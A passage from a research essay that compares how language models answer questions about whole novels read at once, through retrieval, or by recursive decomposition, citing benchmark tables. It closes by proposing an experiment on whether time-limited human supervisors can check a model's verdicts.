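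The estimate is too low if the summary causes the model to miss questions it had answered correctly from memory. If this happened with 4 of the 40 questions about famous novels that it had answered from memory, the summary must have helped with 34 of the other 60, or 57%. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing results question by question and reporting the score on those the model missed without the text. They should ask each question several times without the text, since a single lucky guess would otherwise count as memory.

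The formula changes scores on SagaScale only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% of the questions with the full book. Its closed-book score was at most 11.7%, the best model's score, so its adjusted score is between 76.9% and 79.6%. The correction is larger for *MGAL* (2026), a test that uses general documents instead of novels. Twelve models averaged 73% with the document and 31% without it, which gives an adjusted score of 61%.

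Even an adjusted score can be raised by anything the model remembers when it reads the text. Researchers can check for this by testing the same model on famous and new novels of similar length and difficulty. If its adjusted score is clearly higher on the famous ones, memory is probably still helping.

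## Reading the whole book at once compared with dividing it

Wu and colleagues had to divide every book because their 2021 model could take in only 2,048 tokens. Current models can take in whole novels. Dilmegani's *VELC-Bench*, a fact-checking test last updated in July 2026, used inputs of 1,000,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 850,000 for Claude Fable 5. The longest book in the NoCha test has about 336,000 tokens. Dividing a novel is now a choice, and justifying it requires showing that it produces better answers than reading the whole book or makes the answers easier to check.

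### How well models read a whole novel

One pair of claims on the NoCha project page is about *The Tainted Cup*, in which a character named Nusis studies an object called the reagents key. In the first claim, she can't work out what kind of portal the key opens. The second claim is almost identical, except that she succeeds. The first claim is true, because the "key" is actually a cure for a poison and doesn't open anything.

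Karpinska and colleagues gave models the whole book and one claim at a time. A model got credit only if it judged both the true and the false claim in a pair correctly. A model that called every claim true would therefore score zero, instead of the 50% it would get if each claim were scored separately. Random guessing would score 25%. A model that accepts a true claim only because it mentions the right characters will probably accept the false claim too, and so get no credit for the pair.

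Readers hired to check the labels on single claims agreed with 97.4% of them. If the readers' errors were independent, they would get about 95% of pairs right. The table gives scores on about 350 pairs that six commercial models all attempted. In the last three rows, GPT-4o received only the excerpts that best matched the claim.

| Model | Text it received | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole book | 58.2% |
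| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 50.8% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Whole book | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Whole book | 40.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Whole book | 40.1% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | Whole book | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50 excerpts | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25 excerpts | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5 excerpts | 28.9% |

GPT-4o scored only seven points lower when given fifty excerpts, about 14% of an average book, instead of the full text. With this many pairs, a gap that size could just barely be due to chance. The open-weight models all scored below 25%, probably because they favored one label.

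Older tests of long inputs had made models look much better. In a "needle in a haystack" test, researchers hide an unrelated sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. GPT-4-Turbo scored 100% on one such test at 128,000 tokens.

NoCha is harder partly because the evidence is often spread out. Annotators examined 121 pairs and judged that 12% needed only a sentence or two, 40% needed one longer passage, and 48% needed reasoning about the whole book. The models averaged 59.8% on the pairs that needed a sentence or two and 41.6% on those that needed the whole book.

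These models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

NovelQA uses questions instead of claims. Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* as having 2,305 manually annotated questions on 89 novels. They tested two Claude models on 1,035 of the questions, after cutting the longer books to fit a 200,000-token window and dropping questions about the missing parts. Each question had four possible answers.

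| Type of question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Needs one piece of evidence | 86.9% | 90.1% |
| Asks about a small detail | 73.4% | 84.1% |
| Needs several pieces of evidence | 48.7% | 56.7% |

Many questions in the last group involve counting, such as how often a character does something. Karpinska and colleagues consider these simpler than NoCha's claims because they don't require a reader to infer anything. They also point out that the novels are available online, so models may have memorized them.

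### Finding the evidence and connecting it

*NovelHopQA* varies the length of the text separately from the number of facts a model has to connect. It has 4,000 questions on excerpts from 83 novels. GPT-4o first wrote each question from one paragraph. A program then added up to three more paragraphs that shared keywords with the first, and GPT-4o rewrote the question after each addition so that answering it required all the paragraphs. The table gives the average accuracy of seven models.

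| Paragraphs needed | Only those paragraphs | 64,000-token excerpt | 128,000-token excerpt | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 86.4% | 81.7% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 79.5% | 73.5% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 77.1% | 72.0% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 93.2% | 73.8% | 68.9% | 43.8% |

When the models were given only the paragraphs they needed, they scored just one point lower on questions that required four paragraphs than on questions that required one. When they were given a long excerpt, the gap was about 13 points. The models could therefore connect the facts easily once they had them side by side, and most of the difficulty came from finding them all in a long text. A system that divided a book so that the right passages ended up together might avoid much of this loss.

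Without the text, no model answered more than 7% of the questions correctly, so memory had little effect. The comparison with retrieval is less fair, because the retrieval program had to search the entire novel while the other models read an excerpt guaranteed to contain the evidence. The developers say they removed every question that any model missed when it had the right paragraphs, but they removed only 37 to 42 from each set of 1,000, even though the weakest model alone missed about 90 to 100.

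Newer models also do very well once they have the right part of a story. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same 176 questions about long fiction several times, with only the evidence changed. It scored 18% with ordinary retrieval, 90% with a program that searched a network of story facts, and 100% with the right chapter. Opus 4.8 had helped settle the reference answers, which might have favored it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the right chapter. These results don't show whether either model could have found the evidence in the whole book by itself.

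### Whole novels compared with retrieval

For SagaScale, Du and colleagues compared three ways of answering the same 1,124 questions. A model received the whole novel, the three 512-token passages that best matched the question, or whatever it found with up to eight searches of its own, a method they call agentic retrieval. The table gives the results for models with context windows of a million tokens.

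| Model | Three passages | Agentic retrieval | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 43.5% | 52.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |

Four of these five models gained 14 to 19 points over agentic retrieval by reading the whole novel, but GPT-4.1 mini gained nothing. Across all 12 models, reading whole novels averaged only 27.7%, compared with 55.8% for agentic retrieval, because Du and colleagues counted an answer as wrong whenever the book didn't fit. On books that did fit, reading the whole text was ahead by 4.4 points.

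Most models were less accurate on longer novels, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was about equally accurate at every length up to a million tokens.

Eight searches return at most 8 × 3 × 512 = 12,288 tokens, about 5% of an average English novel in the test. The methods therefore used very different amounts of text. SagaScale also doesn't test recursive decomposition, because retrieval leaves most of the book unread.

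Retrieval did better in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, from November 2026. On QuALITY, a model answered 81.0% of questions correctly with a search through chapter summaries, 79.3% with the full article, and 70.4% with an ordinary search. The chapter-summary search gave the model about a quarter as much text as the full article.

This result is weak evidence about novels. The QuALITY articles were only 5,000 to 7,000 tokens long and had no chapters, so a program had to divide them artificially. With 179 questions, the gap between 81.0% and 79.3% amounts to three answers, and a true difference of five points in either direction would fit the data.

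The chapter-based and direct searches both scored about 56% on NovelQA, but the developers didn't run the same model on whole novels. They list older results of 71.8% for GPT-4 and 66.8% for Claude 2.1, from a partly different set of books. Those models supposedly had the full text, but the novels average over 200,000 tokens and GPT-4 could take in only 128,000, so it must have been given only part of many books.

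### Comparisons in which a model divides the reading

*Storyline Trees* has the closest thing to a direct test on novels. Ou and Lapata ran the same models with several methods on NovelQA, LiteraryQA and DetectiveQA, a set of questions about clues and motives in detective novels. Their baseline gave the model the whole text, cut off if it was too long.

Two of the other methods divide the reading among model calls. MemAgent reads the book in order and revises a short set of notes, much like incremental updating. Tree of Agents gives chunks of the book to separate copies of the model, which then exchange information. Ou and Lapata's method searches the book's scenes using a tree of storylines. The two models had 30 billion and 235 billion parameters.

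| Method | DetectiveQA, 30B | NovelQA, 30B | LiteraryQA, 30B | DetectiveQA, 235B | NovelQA, 235B | LiteraryQA, 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 30.9% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 33.7% | 51.8% | 60.2% |
| MemAgent | 27.4% | 40.1% | 52.7% | 30.0% | 56.3% | 61.2% |
| Tree of Agents | 32.7% | 45.7% | 58.3% | 38.8% | 58.1% | 68.1% |
| Storyline tree | 35.9% | 51.5% | 59.5% | 40.3% | 60.3% | 69.2% |

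With the larger model, Tree of Agents scored five to eight points higher on all three tests than reading the whole text at once. With the smaller model, it scored about two points higher on two tests and three points lower on NovelQA. Dividing the work apparently helps only if the model is good enough to do each part and pass on what matters. MemAgent, which has to keep everything in one set of notes, scored lower than reading the whole text at once on all three tests with the smaller model, and on DetectiveQA with the larger one.

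Cutting off long books probably lowered the whole-text scores on NovelQA. It is less likely to explain the gap on LiteraryQA, where most books are much shorter. The amount of processing also differed. Whole-text reading took one pass per question, while the storyline tree needed a model to process every chapter in advance and then up to ten rounds of searching.

These results appear to conflict with SagaScale's, but the two studies used different models and compared whole-text reading with different methods. Models that read long texts as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro may gain much less from dividing them. Running Tree of Agents on SagaScale with Gemini would help settle the question, but nobody has done this.

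Tree of Agents, with the smaller model, answered only 24% of NovelQA's counting questions correctly, although counting should suit recursive decomposition especially well. Each part can return a number, and the next level only has to add them. But a model may count the same event twice if two characters mention it, or miss one that the text only implies.

### Letting the model decide how to divide

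Wu and colleagues' program cut every book by the same rule. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide. They store the text outside the model as a variable in a Python program. At first the model receives only basic facts about the text, such as its length and a short piece of the beginning. It then writes code to search or split the text, and the code can call a model on any piece and save the replies. In outline, the procedure is:

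```
text = the full input
notes = length of text and a short piece of it
repeat until the code sets a final answer:
    code = model(notes)
    output = run(code)    # the code can call a model on parts of text
    add code and a short piece of output to notes
```

Because the code can contain loops, a few lines can start thousands of calls without filling the main model's window. The table gives results for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on OOLONG-Pairs, where they are F1 scores.

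| Task | Input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With code only | With code and calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA: questions about software | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus: research in 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG: sorting and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs: finding pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

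None of these tasks used novels. GPT-5's context window of 272,000 tokens couldn't hold the BrowseComp-Plus documents or the longest software projects. On those two tasks, nearly all the gain came from searching the text with code, and calling a model on the pieces added only three or four points.

The two OOLONG tasks are more informative about dividing, because their text fit in the context window. Calls raised the OOLONG score from 36 to 56. But that test has only 50 questions, so the 12-point lead over GPT-5 alone amounts to six answers. The method also cost about three times as much ($0.43 per question against $0.14). The gain on OOLONG-Pairs is too large to be chance, even with only 20 questions.

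With another model, Qwen3-Coder, calls improved the scores on both OOLONG tasks but lowered the CodeQA score from 66 to 56. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors.

How the model divided the task also mattered. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive language model. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to divide the problems, it solved 65.6%. Finding a good division was evidently a large part of the difficulty, and Wu and colleagues avoided that step by using a fixed program.

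OOLONG-Pairs resembles the problem of overlooked clues in a novel, because a detail may matter only in combination with another. In the invented story about Mrs. Lane, a model could compare every passage with every other and find the misspelled "receive" next to the joke about it. A 120,000-token novel has 200 passages of 600 tokens, which make 200 × 199/2 = 19,900 pairs. Reading them all would take about 24 million tokens, or 199 times the length of the book. That is a lot of reading, but a person could read any one pair in about five minutes. The model would still have to recognize which of the 19,900 pairs mattered.

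A theoretical argument suggests that dividing a book could have an advantage however large context windows become. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that solved each subproblem in isolation with models that could see all the earlier work. With enough training data, both did well on problems like those in training. On longer problems, the models that saw all the earlier work failed because they had learned to rely on patterns in the surrounding text, such as an earlier value that happened to equal the final answer. The models that worked in isolation could not see those patterns and stayed accurate.

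Recursive decomposition depends on each subproblem having an answer that doesn't change with its surroundings. That is true of the formal problems Yang and colleagues studied, such as nested arithmetic, but often false of novels. For example, the request for someone's "hand" in *Pride and Prejudice* can be misread without the rest of its chapter. Hiding the rest of the book prevents a model from using misleading patterns but also removes the context needed to understand the passage.

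### An experiment that would isolate the benefit

To measure the effect of dividing a book, researchers would need to run one model on the same questions under five conditions. The books should be new and short enough to fit in the model's context window.

| Condition | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| No text | Measures memory and guessing |
| Only the passages with the evidence | Shows whether the model can answer once it has the evidence |
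| Whole book | Is the alternative that dividing has to beat |
| Retrieved passages | Shows whether reading less text is enough to explain a gain |
| Divided reading of the whole book | Is the method under test |

The benefit of dividing a book is the model's score when it reads the book in parts minus its score when it reads the whole book at once. If divided reading scores higher than whole-book reading but not higher than retrieval, the model may have benefited only from seeing less irrelevant text.

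All the methods should also be allowed the same number of tokens, but which method needs more depends on how many questions are asked about the book. The summary tree for a 120,000-token book has 224 steps, and each can use up to 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 459,000. For a single question, a fair comparison would let the whole-book model use nearly four times the length of the book, perhaps by answering several times and taking a vote. With 30 questions, rereading the book for each one takes 3.6 million tokens, while the same tree can be used for all 30. Researchers would have to report how many questions each tree was used for, and test whether the tree remained accurate when it was built before anyone knew the questions.

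A comparison also needs enough questions to detect a difference between methods. Suppose exactly one of two methods is right on 20% of the questions. The comparison would then need about 625 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gap in accuracy, and more if many of the questions came from the same books. NoCha and SagaScale are large enough, but the QuALITY comparison was not.

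Existing studies each have part of this design. SagaScale has whole-text, retrieval and no-text conditions but no divided reading. NovelHopQA adds a condition with only the needed paragraphs, but it also lacks divided reading and uses excerpts. *Storyline Trees* compares whole texts, retrieval and divided reading with the same models, but the budgets are unequal and its main results include no score without the text. Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of code from the effect of calling a model on the pieces, though not on novels. Separating those effects would be a useful addition to this design.

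### Whether books still test decomposition

There is a good case that novels no longer serve their original purpose as tests of recursive decomposition. Models can now take in a whole book at once, and the best results on SagaScale came from supplying the full text. If a summary tree now does worse than whole-book reading, developers can just leave out the tree. A test that makes division unavoidable would need far more text, such as the BrowseComp-Plus inputs, which are as long as 47 to 87 average NoCha novels.

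Larger context windows let a model read a whole novel at once, but a person still needs about 12 hours to read one, and a supervisor with 15 minutes can't tell whether the model's summary is right. For scalable oversight, people's reading time was always a more important limit than the model's context window. When the model can read the whole book, the difference W − D measures how many points developers lose by requiring steps that a person can check, and they might accept a loss of two points but probably not twenty.

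Reading the model's explanation is a poor substitute for checking the steps. Karpinska and colleagues found that models often gave inaccurate explanations even for claims they had judged correctly, so a supervisor who trusted a plausible explanation could be misled about the book.

The second argument seems stronger to the extent that the goal is oversight, but the experiments above don't test it. They measure how often a model is right, and none of them has a person with limited time decide whether to believe it. NoCha's claims would suit such an experiment. A model would read the whole book and judge a claim, and people who had never read the book would have 15 minutes to accept or reject its verdict. Everyone would get the verdict, an explanation and a searchable copy of the book, and one group would also get a tree that traced each part of the answer to short passages. Researchers would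 then use the original readers' labels to compare how often each group was right.

The experiment should use pairs that need reasoning about the whole book, since anyone could settle many of the others with a text search. It should also include a group that can ask a second model to check the first. If that group did as well as the people with the tree, dividing the book would have added little, at least while the second model could be trusted and didn't make the same mistakes as the first.
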